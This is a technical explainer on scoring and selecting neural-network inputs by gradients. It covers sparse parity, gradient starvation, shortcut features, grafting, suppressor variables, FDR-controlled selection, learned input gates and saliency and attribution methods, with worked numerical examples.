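A ReLU unit gives relevant and irrelevant inputs different gradients because it passes a gradient back only when its weighted sum is positive. Barak and colleagues analyze a single ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1, with the correlation loss −yŷ. The mean gradient for weight i is minus the average of y·xᵢ, counting zero for every example in which the unit is off. If input i is relevant, xᵢ appears twice in y·xᵢ and cancels, leaving the product of the other k − 1 relevant inputs. If it is irrelevant, y·xᵢ is a product of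 k + 1 inputs. The gradient therefore measures how strongly the unit's on-off pattern correlates with a product of k − 1 inputs when input i is relevant, and of k + 1 inputs when it is irrelevant.

These correlations are called Fourier coefficients. With all weights at 1, the unit takes a majority vote, turning on when most of the inputs are +1, and this vote correlates more strongly with the product of fewer inputs. A function has a Fourier gap of γ if the absolute value of its coefficient for every set of k − 1 relevant inputs is at least γ larger than that of its coefficient for every set made of all k relevant inputs and one other input.

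With n = 5 and k = 2, there are 32 possible examples, and the unit is on in 16 of them. For the relevant input x₁, y·x₁ = x₂. Among the 16 examples, x₂ is +1 in 11 and −1 in 5, so the mean gradient is −(11 − 5)/32 = −0.1875. For the irrelevant input x₃, the product x₁x₂x₃ is +1 in 7 and −1 in 9, so the mean gradient is +0.0625. The gradients for the relevant inputs are three times as large in size, although neither x₁ nor x₂ correlates with the label. If the unit starts with a different pattern of +1 and −1 weights, the signs of the gradients change but their sizes don't. A signed sum over many such units would therefore tend to cancel, which is a reason to combine a column by its length.

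A small batch can easily miss the difference. The gradient is +1 or −1 for half the individual examples and 0 for the rest, so an average over 100 examples has a standard error of about 0.07, more than half the gap of 0.125. It takes about 3,100 examples to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the gap.

The number of examples needed to find the relevant inputs from the first gradient rises steeply with k. For a majority vote, the gap shrinks in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/2), while the noise falls only with the square root of the number of examples, so the method needs about n^(k−1) examples, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. With 51 inputs, that is about 51 examples for a pair but about 130,000 for a group of four. The theorem that Barak and colleagues prove for ordinary two-layer networks covers only even k. According to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025),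 a method that uses only the signs of the gradients can learn a sparse parity in a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of n, but it also needs batches of about n^(k−1) examples.

Network design affects how precise the gradients have to be. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) uses units that each read a pool of only s inputs, so the informative gradients shrink with s instead of with n, the total number of inputs. This requires a wider network, because some pool has to contain a relevant input's partners. With enough such units, a single round of gradients identifies any sparse parity of the given size.

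### Progress while the loss is flat

Barak and colleagues then trained real networks on the task, with up to 30 inputs, of which up to 4 were relevant. They tried 15 configurations and batch sizes from 1 to 1,024. For every combination, at least a fifth of the runs succeeded within 100,000 steps at some learning rate. The loss typically stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly.

The timing of success is evidence against this being a random search that eventually gets lucky, although it looks like one from the loss alone. A random search is most likely to succeed at its first attempts, yet in a million trials no run succeeded near the start. Runs from the same initial weights also tended to finish at similar times even when they saw different batches, so the outcome depended mostly on those weights.

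The researchers found that the largest distance any weight had moved from its initial value grew steadily while the loss and accuracy barely changed. This measure behaved differently when a network trained on pure noise. For a simplified network that multiplies k linear functions, they proved that when k is at least 3, nearly all of the training time passes before the error falls below 49 per cent. So a flat loss is no reason to stop logging or to treat the scores as noise, and movement per input is particularly informative at this stage.

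Parity is an artificial task, but something similar happens in other tasks. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) examined networks trained on problems such as addition and breadth-first search, and found learned features that form before the loss improves. Removing one of these features generally raised the test loss more than removing a random one. However, removing the feature for the first operand in 16-bit arithmetic made no significant difference.

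### When the gradient carries almost no information

For some targets, every score built from averaged gradients fails. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) considered parities in which any subset of d inputs might be the relevant one, which gives 2^d possible targets. They measured how much the mean gradient at fixed weights depends on the true target by its variance across targets, and proved that this variance is at most G²/2^d, where G² is a bound on the mean squared gradient of the network's output.

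For d = 30, the typical difference between one target's gradient and another's is at most G/32,768. In the experiments, a network with one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units did no better than chance after a reasonable training time once d reached about 30. The bound holds for every architecture, so making the network wider or deeper doesn't by itself avoid the problem. The bound also shows why sparse parity is easier. With 51 inputs there are only 1,275 possible pairs, so the same theorem allows the gradient to vary far more from target to target.

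The theorem concerns a target drawn at random. According to the paper, a parity known in advance need not be hard to learn, since one can design a network for it. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) still proves that, for one-hidden-layer ReLU networks trained with a form of gradient descent that includes random perturbations, the difficulty of learning even a fixed parity grows exponentially with its size.

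Part of the problem is that averaging gradients over many examples nearly erases information that the individual gradients contain. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that a suitable algorithm can reconstruct the parity from the gradients on a list of individual random inputs. It also proves that gradient descent with small batches can learn parities efficiently from a carefully constructed initial network.

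Real inputs are rarely as uninformative as the coin flips in these problems. *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Shi, Wei and Liang, 2022) models images as combinations of patterns, some of which are relevant to the class and individually correlate with it. It proves that gradient descent on a two-layer network first finds a rough version of the useful features, then improves them, and finally learns an accurate classifier from them. If the inputs are uniformly random instead, no efficient algorithm that works from averages over the data can learn even a weak predictor. An early score is therefore most trustworthy when the relevant inputs individually correlate with the label, and even then it reflects a first approximation.

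### How small early differences grow

In the table, the gradient for input 1 starts at twice the gradient for input 2 and is about eight times as large by time 2.5. The growth compounds because the gradient for each of the weights uⱼ and vⱼ contains the other weight, so when one grows, the other grows faster.

Göring and colleagues propose a similar mechanism for nonlinear networks. By chance, some hidden units start out better aligned with the target, so they receive larger updates, which align them further. As the shared error shrinks, weight decay outweighs the gradient updates in the less aligned units. A few units become specialised, with large weights on the relevant inputs, while most stay close to their initial weights.

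They offered this as a hypothesis and then built it into a theory of the trained network. A version that treated all inputs alike predicted roughly when learning would begin but greatly underestimated how much the network would improve afterwards. Giving each input its own adjustable weight scale corrected this underestimate, and the theory then matched the test error of networks trained on sparse parity with various amounts of data and noise. Training used gradient descent with weight decay and added random noise, so the match is less direct evidence about other optimisers.

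*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes how units become active when training starts from very small weights. At first, every unit is dormant, meaning too small to affect the output. Each dormant unit grows at a rate that depends on how well its output correlates with the current error. The first to reach a threshold becomes active, and the loss drops. The active units then settle at the best fit they can reach together, and the remaining error determines how fast the other units grow.

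In a diagonal linear network, each unit belongs to one input, and the next input to become active is the first whose accumulated gradient reaches a fixed size. The accumulated gradient is the signed gradient for the product uⱼvⱼ, summed over time. In the example, that gradient starts at size 2 for input 1 and size 1 for input 2, so input 2 should take twice as long to become active. With weights that start at 0.01, the products reach half their final values at times 2.5 and 4.6, which is already close to the predicted ratio. The prediction is exact only as the initial weights approach zero, but it shows why a cumulative log can be more informative than any single reading, because the gradient an input accumulates while another is ahead still counts toward its own threshold.

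The initial weights can also change the order in which inputs become significant. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to deeper diagonal networks. The time an input needs to become significant is a distance, set by its initial weights, divided by a speed, set by its correlation with the target. An input with half the speed of another can still come first if it has less than half the distance to go. In the two-layer network of the table, the starting direction stops mattering as the initial weights shrink, but with three or more layers it still matters however small they are. It therefore makes sense to repeat an early ranking from several random starts before relying on it.

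### Gradient starvation

An input's gradient can also shrink because the network has already fitted the data using another input. Networks that sort examples into two classes usually train on the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−m)). The margin m is the output multiplied by the correct label, +1 or −1, so it is large when the network is confidently right. The size of the error signal at the output is 1/(1 + e^m), which falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to about 0.047 at a margin of 3. Every weight gradient in the network contains this factor.

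Suppose x₂ matches the label in 90 per cent of examples. In a linear model with zero weights, the size of its mean gradient is 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4. If the model then learns from another input until every example has a margin of 3, the gradient for x₂ drops to about 0.038, although x₂ predicts the label as well as before. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, in an analysis where the more frequent of two features slows the learning of the rarer one.

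*Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates that one feature can keep a network from learning another, using points in a plane and a network of 500 hidden units. When no straight line could separate the two classes, the network used both coordinates. After a slight shift of the points, the horizontal coordinate alone could separate the classes by a small margin, and the network ignored the vertical one. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and Adam did not change this.

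The paper defines one feature as starving another if making the first stronger weakens the trained network's response to the second. It proves that this happens whenever two features of unequal strength are coupled, under the fairly restrictive assumptions that the task has two classes and the network is so wide that its output is nearly linear in its weights. The features in the theorem are directions in the space of weight gradients, so they need not correspond to single inputs.

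An experiment with coloured digits tested the idea on a larger network, which had to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 after training with a quarter of the labels wrong. An image's colour matched its label in 80 or 90 per cent of training cases but only 10 per cent of test cases. Ordinary training gave a test accuracy of 23.7 per cent. Penalising large outputs instead of large weights raised it to 68.4 per cent, close to the 73 per cent of a network that saw only grey images. Both networks trained on coloured images had learned the colour, but the one with the penalty made far less confident predictions from it and had also learned the shapes. The researchers tuned all the methods on the test condition, so the result for the penalty is a best case.

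Other groups have since measured the fading gradients directly. *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) recorded gradient sizes separately for the parts of a network that process different kinds of data. Under a shared loss, the gradient for images, the weaker source, soon faded. When each source also had its own loss, both gradients stayed substantial. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) studied a classifier of microscope slides that adds the outputs of two branches, one for the tissue's overall composition and one for its spatial arrangement. The spatial branch's gradient shrank when both branches trained together, but rebounded when the compositional branch was trained first and then held fixed.

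If a group of inputs has a low score late in training but its gradient rebounds once the dominant part of the network can no longer reduce the error, those inputs could still help reduce it. The early part of the log can also help identify such inputs, because a starved input may have had a clear gradient before the leading input began to dominate. Starving the other inputs can be beneficial when the leading input remains reliable on new data, because it can prevent overfitting.

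### Easy inputs against reliable ones

Which input a network favours during training depends partly on how easily the network can use it. Hermann and colleagues call this availability, and their experiments with amplified variables and large coloured circles showed that it can outweigh predictive power. Their two variables were correlated, so some reliance on the less predictive one was justified, and they measured the bias relative to the best possible classifier. In one test, the less predictive variable was right 85 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the other, but had 64 times the amplitude. Networks with several layers relied on it far more than the best classifier would. They also proved, for a simplified setting, that very wide two-layer ReLU networks have this bias and linear ones don't.

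Weight gradients can be used to measure availability in real data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) uses the neural tangent kernel, a table containing the dot product of the output's weight gradients for every pair of examples. If the kernel tends to group examples the same way a feature does, gradient descent learns that feature quickly. This similarity doesn't show whether the feature predicts the correct label, which the paper measures separately.

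*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyzes theoretically how an easy feature can keep a network from learning a harder one. The label depends on the product of two inputs, while a third input, the shortcut, agrees with the label in most examples. At first, the weights for the product and the shortcut grow at a similar proportional rate, but the shortcut has a much larger head start. Once the shortcut dominates the output, the margins on most examples become large, the error signals shrink, and the other weights nearly stop growing. If the shortcut is almost always right, the network ends up wrong on nearly every example where the shortcut is wrong, and right on nearly all the others. This happens even when there is enough data to learn the product without the shortcut present.

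A less reliable shortcut gives the network more opportunity to learn from the other two inputs. Suppose the shortcut agrees with the label in three quarters of examples. In a simplified version of the model, the shortcut's weights stop growing at a margin of about 1.1, where the error signal is 0.25 on the examples it gets right and 0.75 on the rest. The two groups then push its weights equally hard in opposite directions (0.75 × 0.25 = 0.25 × 0.75), so its mean gradient is zero. The error signals are still large, however, so the other two inputs continue to receive a gradient. In simulations with a weaker shortcut, some units learned the product after about 500 steps, while others kept the shortcut.

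Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, tested availability with noisy parities, making a feature harder to learn by spreading it over more inputs. One dataset combined five easy features, each right 60 per cent of the time, with one that was always right. With 8,000 training examples, a plain fully connected network and a small transformer both fitted the training data almost perfectly, but they generally failed to use the always-right feature once it covered 10 or more inputs. Training on fresh examples at every step improved the fully connected network, but the transformer often did worse.

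In a simpler test with two features, one correct 85 per cent of the time and the other varying in size and reliability, both networks learned to use the better feature in every case once they had at least 80,000 examples. The transformer also received more training steps as the dataset grew. These runs show that a ranking by early gradients or early movement can change when the same network gets more data and training time. They all used Adam or a close variant, so they don't show what plain gradient descent would do.

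## Selecting inputs by gradient size when inputs are correlated

Gradient starvation makes a predictive input look unimportant once the model has learned from another one. Correlation between inputs can also give an input unrelated to the target a large gradient partway through training. Both effects are easiest to follow in a method that adds inputs to a model one at a time.

### Grafting

Perkins, Lacker and Theiler (2003), in *Grafting*, build a model by testing the gradients of weights that it doesn't use yet. The name is short for "gradient feature testing". The method relies on an L1 penalty, which adds p times the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss. Weight decay only shrinks weights, but an L1 penalty holds many of them at exactly zero. For a linear model, the steps are:

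1. Standardise the inputs, set every input weight to zero and fit the bias alone.
2. Compute the mean loss gradient of each unused weight, at its value of zero.
3. Stop if the largest of these gradients is no bigger than p.
4. Otherwise, add the weight with the largest gradient to the model and refit all the weights in use.
5. Go back to step 2.

The threshold in step 3 comes from comparing how a small change in an unused weight affects the loss and the penalty. Let g be the loss gradient of that weight. Moving the weight from zero by a tiny amount ε, in the direction that reduces the loss, lowers the loss by |g|ε and raises the penalty by pε, so the total falls only if |g| is larger than p. When no unused weight has a gradient that large, no small change to the model can improve it. If the loss is convex, as in linear and logistic regression, the model is then at the global minimum, so grafting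 does as well as penalised training on all the inputs. In a network, it may be only at a local minimum.

The weight with the largest gradient is not always the best one to add, because the gradient measures only how fast the loss starts to fall, and another weight may reduce it more overall. Perkins and colleagues accept this because finding the best weight would require a separate fit for every candidate. By their estimate, ignoring a constant, selecting s of n weights takes time ns + s³/3, compared with n² for optimising all the weights together. For 10 weights selected from 1,000, that is about 10,000 compared with 1,000,000.

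The network version starts with no hidden units. At each step, it adds the connection with the largest gradient, from an input to either an existing hidden unit or a new one.

Perkins and colleagues tested both versions on an artificial task with ten informative inputs, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. The label was +1 if the largest of the ten exceeded about 0.87. With 90 irrelevant inputs added and 1,000 training examples, the network version picked out the informative inputs almost perfectly and had by far the lowest error of the methods compared. It also had the lowest error when the 90 extra inputs were copies of the informative ones. A simple filter, which took the ten inputs most correlated with the label, did worst there because it could choose several copies of the same input.

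Grafting failed when there were 1,000 inputs and only 100 training examples. With so little data, some irrelevant inputs matched the labels better by chance than the informative ones did, and grafting selected them. Only two methods did much better than guessing, both of them support vector machines (a standard type of classifier) that used all the inputs.

In tests on real data, nearly every method easily told handwritten zeros from other digits, but grafting needed only about 1 per cent of the 649 measurements. Its linear version trained in 1.1 seconds, while a linear model fitted to all the measurements took 350 seconds. On heart recordings with 278 inputs, grafting used a small fraction of the inputs and had an error rate of about 25 per cent, compared with about 20 per cent for the best method.

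These experiments also used a fixed penalty for each selected input. With the L1 penalty alone, Perkins and colleagues often found no value of p that both gave good predictions and excluded inputs that were largely irrelevant.

Grafting can't detect inputs that matter only in combination, as in sparse parity. Every candidate's gradient is zero at the first step, so the method stops before selecting anything. This happens even in the network version, because a new hidden unit starts with a single connection.

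### An input that helps without predicting

Suppose a sensor near the brain records a signal of interest y plus interference d from the heartbeat, and a second sensor records only the heartbeat:

x₁ = y + d

x₂ = d

Let y and d be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A linear model predicts y from the inputs x₁ = y + d and x₂ = d, with half squared error as the loss. When both weights are zero, the error is −y. The mean gradient for w₁ is the average of −y(y + d), which is −1, and the mean gradient for w₂ is the average of −yd, which is 0.

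Fitting x₁ alone gives it a weight of 0.5, a compromise between capturing y and excluding d. The error is then −0.5y + 0.5d. The gradient for w₁ is now zero, but the gradient for w₂ is 0.5, because the prediction now contains the heartbeat, which x₂ can be used to subtract. The best model has weights (1, −1), which give x₁ − x₂ = y with no error. The gradient of its output is therefore as large with respect to x₂ as with respect to x₁, although x₂ by itself gives no information about y.

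An input like x₂ is called a suppressor variable. It improves a prediction by removing unwanted variation from another input.

The table adds two more inputs for comparison, an exact copy of x₁ and a column of random numbers.

| Input | Gradient size at zero weights | Gradient size after fitting x₁ alone |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ (suppressor) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Copy of x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Random numbers | 0 | 0 |

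It takes both columns to tell the three inputs apart, because the suppressor looks like the random numbers in the first column and the copy looks like them in the second.

Whether grafting selects x₂ depends on the penalty. With strength p, the fitted weight on x₁ alone is (1 − p)/2, and the gradient for w₂ has the same size. Grafting adds x₂ only if (1 − p)/2 is larger than p, that is, if p is below 1/3. At p = 0.4, it stops with x₁ alone and a weight of 0.3. At p = 0.1, it adds x₂ and ends with weights of 0.8 and −0.7. (These figures use the inputs as they stand. Standardising x₁, as grafting normally does, lowers the limit from 0.33 to 0.29.)

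Ordinary gradient descent trains both weights at once, so the change is gradual. With very small steps from zero weights, the gradient for w₂ grows in size from 0 to about 0.27 at time 0.86 (time is again the learning rate times the number of steps). By then, the gradient for w₁ has fallen to the same size. After that, the suppressor has the larger gradient, and the ratio of w₂'s gradient to w₁'s approaches 1.6. Logging the total movement of the weights doesn't help, since both end up moving by 1. Only the early gradients show that x₁ predicts the target and x₂ doesn't.

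### Whether a suppressor is important

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, use the same two-sensor example to warn against reading a classifier's weights as a map of the brain. They also construct a case in which the best linear combination of two channels gives the suppressor twice the weight of the other channel. Two classes differ in their average on the first channel but not on the second, the suppressor, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. The correlation with the class is 0.83 for the first channel alone, 0.04 for the second alone, and 0.92 for the combination.

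They argue that the ranking's usefulness depends on its purpose. A surgeon who wants to know which tissue supports a function would be misled by the weights and might cut in the wrong place. But a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate through brain signals needs accurate decoding, which the second channel improves.

For the surgeon's purpose, Haufe and colleagues replace each weight with the covariance between that input and the model's output, up to a common scale. They call the result an activation pattern. In the example above, the best model's output is y, so the pattern is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Those are also the gradient sizes at zero weights, and not by coincidence. A linear model fitted by least squares leaves an error that is uncorrelated with every input, so an input's covariance with the output equals its covariance with the target. With centred data, that covariance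 is exactly what the starting gradient measures. For a finished model, the pattern takes two lines:

```
F = model outputs − their mean
pattern = transpose(X − column means of X) · F / N
```

The calculation needs only inputs and predictions, so people also apply it to models that aren't simple weighted sums. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, a brain-imaging study, reports these covariances instead of its kernel regression weights.

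In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) tentatively propose that an input can be important only if it is statistically associated with the target. They derive what common explanation methods give for a two-input problem with a suppressor. If the noise in the two inputs has correlation c and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the best classifier's weights are in the ratio 1 to −c·s₁/s₂. Any method that scores inputs by their gradient therefore gives the suppressor some importance whenever c isn't zero. So do integrated gradients, LIME and the usual form of SHAP, three widely used attribution methods.

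Methods that perturb the inputs have the same problem. Permutation importance shuffles one input's values across the examples and measures how much worse the model gets. In the heartbeat example, shuffling x₂ raises the mean loss from 0 to 1, which is twice the loss of a model that always outputs zero. Keeping only the top-ranked inputs doesn't solve the problem either, because a suppressor can rank first.

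The methods that gave the suppressor a score of exactly zero all used the correlations in the data as well as the model. One is the activation pattern. Another averages the output at each value of an input, letting the other inputs vary with it as they do in the data, and measures how much that average changes as the input's value changes.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) notes that an explanation listing the smallest changes needed to alter a prediction may include a suppressor, even though changing the suppressor in the world can't affect the target. For example, reducing the heartbeat signal at the second sensor would change the model's output but not the brain signal.

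The case for counting x₂ as important is that the model predicts better with it. Adding x₂ to x₁ reduces the loss from 0.25 to 0, although x₂ alone doesn't reduce it at all. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) calls such an input a suppressor, meaning that it is independent of the target but becomes dependent on it once the other input is known. An engineer deciding which sensors to maintain should keep the one that measures x₂.

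Under the rule that Wilming and colleagues propose, every input in sparse parity would count as unimportant, even though the relevant inputs together determine the label. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out interactions of this kind and that real suppressors are seldom perfectly unrelated to the target. The rule works as a test of whether an input carries information by itself, but it excludes too much to be a general definition of importance.

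It is unclear how often suppressors distort rankings in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* suggests that the frequency probably varies between fields, and recommends simulations with realistic data in which the right answer is known. An easy precaution for a gradient-based ranking is to report the starting gradient or the activation pattern next to the later score. If either of these is near zero for an input but the later score is high, the score comes from the input's relationship with other inputs.

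### Copies of an input

*Feature Selection* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes irrelevant inputs, which can't separate the classes, from redundant inputs, which can separate them but add no information beyond an input already chosen. After fitting, the gradient is small for both kinds of input.

An exact copy of x₁ has the same gradient as x₁, so fitting x₁ brings both gradients to zero. With an L1 penalty, both gradients instead stop at size p, where the loss and the penalty balance. Grafting adds an input only if the size of its gradient is above p, so it leaves the copy out. This is an extreme form of the gradient starvation described earlier.

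A noisy copy of x₁, made by adding independent noise, also has zero gradient once x₁ has been fitted without a penalty, because the error is uncorrelated with both x₁ and the noise. But at zero weights its gradient is 1, the same as for x₁, because the noise doesn't change the covariance with y. Standardising the inputs gives x₁ the larger gradient, because the noisy copy is divided by a larger standard deviation.

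Grafting chooses arbitrarily between exact copies of an input, so a low score justifies discarding an input only if you keep the one that replaced it. If x₁ comes from an expensive laboratory test and its copy from a cheap one, the ranking won't show that the cheap test would be enough.

Ordinary training spreads the weight instead. Exact copies receive identical gradients at every step, so if they start at zero, they share the weight equally. With ten copies of x₁ in the heartbeat example, each copy ends at 0.1 while x₂, the suppressor, ends at −1, so a ranking by input gradient puts x₂ first, with a gradient ten times as large as any copy's. If the copies start from random weights, plain gradient descent never removes the initial differences between them, and their order depends only on the random start. This holds for the first-layer columns of any network. It is safer to group nearly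 identical inputs, sum their signed weights or input gradients, and rank the group as one input.

### Limiting the share of false selections

Grafting's threshold p is a penalty strength, and it doesn't indicate how many inputs were selected by chance. *Provable FDR Control for Deep Feature Selection* (Sawaya, 2025) gives a method for deep networks with a guarantee on the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of selected inputs that are null. An input is null if it provides no further information about the target once all the other inputs are known.

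By this definition, a suppressor isn't null, so selecting it is correct. Two exact copies of an informative input are both null, because neither adds information once the other is known, but the theory excludes this case.

The method trains two networks on separate halves of the data and checks whether they agree on the direction of each input's effect:

```
split the examples at random into two equal halves
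for each half h:
    train a fresh network on h for a fixed number of steps
    xi_h = input gradients of the output, summed over the examples in h
M = sign(xi_1 × xi_2) × min(|xi_1|, |xi_2|)     # one value per input
cutoff = smallest u ≥ 0 for which
         count(M < −u) / max(1, count(M > u)) ≤ target share
select the inputs with M > cutoff
```

M is 4 if an input's sums in the two halves are 6 and 4, and −3 if they are 3 and −5. For a null input, positive and negative sums are equally likely, so M is as likely to fall below −u as above a cutoff u. The number of inputs below −u therefore estimates the number of null inputs above u. If 50 inputs lie above u and 5 lie below −u, the estimated share of false selections is 5/50, or 10 per cent.

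The method requires a score that can be positive or negative. This excludes the length of a weight-gradient column and the root mean square that otherwise suits input gradients, since neither can be negative.

The proof that null inputs behave symmetrically uses weight gradients. It compares two training runs, the second with its inputs and initial first-layer weights rotated in the same way. Every weighted sum is the same in both runs, so the error signals are too. Each first-layer gradient is an error signal times an input, so the second run's gradients are rotated versions of the first's, and its weights stay rotated in the same way after every step. If the rotation leaves the directions that determine the target unchanged, and neither the data nor the random initial weights favour any of the remaining directions, both runs are equally probable. So a null input's gradient sum has no preferred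 sign, and its distribution approaches a normal curve as the number of inputs grows.

This argument works at any step of training, whether or not the network has converged, and puts no limit on the network's depth or width. Sawaya proves that, as the number of inputs grows, the FDR ends up no higher than the chosen target. The main conditions are:

- The first layer is fully connected, and training uses stochastic gradient descent for a number of steps fixed in advance.
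- The target depends on the inputs through relatively few weighted sums.
- The inputs have the rotational symmetry just described.
- A substantial fraction of all the inputs is relevant, and most of their effects have the same sign in both halves.

The third condition is the hardest to meet when inputs are correlated. In the heartbeat example, the target is y = x₁ − x₂. The remaining direction, x₁ + x₂, equals y + 2d and is correlated with the target, which violates the condition's symmetry requirement. The condition also excludes many sets of discrete inputs, such as independent ±1 values. The fourth condition rules out searching for a handful of relevant inputs among many thousands. The theory also doesn't cover training with Adam.

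Sawaya tested the method on 500 inputs, half of them relevant, with a target of 10 per cent. The table gives averages over 20 runs with independent normally distributed inputs. In each cell, the first figure is the share of selected inputs that were irrelevant, and the second is the share of relevant inputs found.

| Examples | Fully connected network | Convolutional network | Recurrent network (LSTM) |
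|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 7.5%, 83% | 9.4%, 99.8% | 10.1%, 100% |
| 1,000 | 6.0%, 19% | 7.5%, 55% | 7.2%, 64% |
| 500 | 8.7%, 3% | 8.7%, 6% | 4.7%, 4% |

The share of false selections stayed near or below the target throughout, but with 500 examples the method found almost none of the relevant inputs. The guarantee doesn't cover missed inputs, so a procedure that selects no inputs would satisfy it. Neural Gaussian Mirror, an earlier method that Sawaya ran with shortcuts to save time, found 38 per cent of the relevant inputs with 500 examples, but 24 per cent of its selections were false.

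Another experiment used correlated inputs, with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours that halved with each further step along the list. The share of false selections stayed under control, although the theory doesn't cover this case. This result is encouraging for mild correlation but provides little evidence about near-copies or strong suppressors.

The signed sum can miss a relevant input when its positive and negative gradients cancel. If the target is x₁² and x₁ is symmetric around zero, the input gradient is 2x₁, which averages to zero, so the method will tend to miss x₁ however much data there is. Splitting the data also leaves each network with only half the examples. Repeating the procedure over 20 random splits and combining the selections reduced the share of selected inputs that were irrelevant and found more of the relevant ones, but took about nine hours on four graphics processors.

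### Learned input gates

A different approach is to let training choose the inputs by giving each one an adjustable gate. Pad, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *SAND*, replace every input xⱼ during training with

aⱼxⱼ + (1 − aⱼ)zⱼ

where zⱼ is random noise and aⱼ is a gate trained along with the weights. A gate of 1 passes the input unchanged, and a gate of 0 passes only noise. The layer rescales the gates so that their squares always add up to k, the number of inputs the user wants. Opening one gate therefore closes others a little, which makes those inputs noisier and less useful, so their gates close further. By the end of training, about k gates are close to 1 and the rest close to 0. The method keeps the k largest and sets the others to zero, without retraining the network.

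The gates learn from input gradients. Before the rescaling, the derivative of the loss with respect to aⱼ is the loss's gradient with respect to the jth gated input, multiplied by xⱼ − zⱼ. Unlike a saliency map, the gates accumulate this signal while the network adapts to them.

Pad and colleagues compared SAND with four other selection methods on nine datasets, and SAND was usually among the best. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it classified 96.2 per cent of images correctly using 60 of the 784 pixels, compared with 97.8 per cent for a network that used every pixel. It was clearly weaker on Madelon, an artificial dataset, where it reached 73 per cent and the best method reached 86 per cent. On a dataset of human activities with 6 informative inputs and 100 added noise inputs, it had the lowest accuracy of the five methods by a small margin, though it made only two wrong selections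 in ten runs.

SAND always returns k inputs, even if none of them is informative, and it doesn't estimate how many are false selections. In the heartbeat example, k has the same role as p in grafting. The best single input is x₁, and setting k = 2 adds the suppressor.

Gates can also be added to a trained network. *Post-Hoc Feature Selection Layer for Neural Networks Interpretability* (Suwa, Silveira e Silva and Grisci, 2026) freezes the original weights and trains only one multiplier per input, with an L1 penalty that pushes unneeded multipliers towards zero. On artificial data with 30 informative inputs out of 100, about 91 per cent of the 30 top-ranked inputs were informative. Integrated gradients and the other attribution methods tested reached 96 to 99 per cent, and their top 30 also changed less when the training data changed. For a network that is already trained, these results favour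 attribution over adding gates.

The choice of method for a model not yet built depends on which mistake would do the most harm. SAND suits cases where the number of inputs is fixed, such as a device with room for ten sensors, and the accuracy of the final network matters more than the meaning of each selection. Grafting suits linear or small models that have many candidate inputs but need only a few, especially when duplicates are common. Sawaya's method is the better choice when each false selection wastes money, as when a laboratory has to follow up every gene on a list, provided that there are several examples per input and the correlations are mild. The activation pattern is a more direct way than any of the three to tell whether an input is related to the target at all. Checking whether a selected set is sufficient requires retraining without the discarded inputs.

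## Scoring inputs by saliency, attribution and gradient outer products

The selection methods above determine which inputs a model gets. Once a network is trained, it is more common to score the inputs it already has, either at one example to explain a single output or across the whole data set.

### Four scores for a single example

Let f be the output to explain, such as one class's score, and let x be the example.

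Plain saliency scores input j by the size of ∂f/∂xⱼ, the output's response to a small change in that input. In their 2013 work on saliency maps, Simonyan and colleagues note that Baehrens and colleagues had used a similar technique in 2010. For a colour pixel, which has three coordinates, Simonyan and colleagues used the largest of the three gradients.

Image classifiers turn class scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Simonyan and colleagues took gradients of the scores instead of the probabilities because a class's probability also rises when the scores of other classes fall. But *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same quantity to every class's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Adding 100x₅ to every score, for example, adds 100 to each score's gradient for input 5 without changing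 any prediction. The added quantity cancels in the difference between two classes' scores, so the gradient of that difference is a safer choice.

Gradient times input is xⱼ·∂f/∂xⱼ. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. The estimate is exact in a linear model, where the product is the input's weight times its value, which is its contribution to the sum. However, an input whose value is zero always scores zero. If black is encoded as 0, a map of these scores can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier recognises the ball correctly.

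Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compares the example with a baseline x′, an input chosen to represent the absence of any signal:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × average of ∂f/∂xⱼ along the straight line from x′ to x

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. They therefore divide the whole difference between the two outputs among the inputs, which is useful when the output is an amount, such as an insurance premium.

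SmoothGrad addresses a different problem, the speckled look of saliency maps. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) gradually altered an image, by so little that the start and end looked identical to a person. The network classified every version correctly, yet the gradient for a single pixel changed sharply. SmoothGrad therefore averages ∂f/∂xⱼ over copies of x with random noise added. A noise level of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values worked well, and more than 50 copies made little difference.

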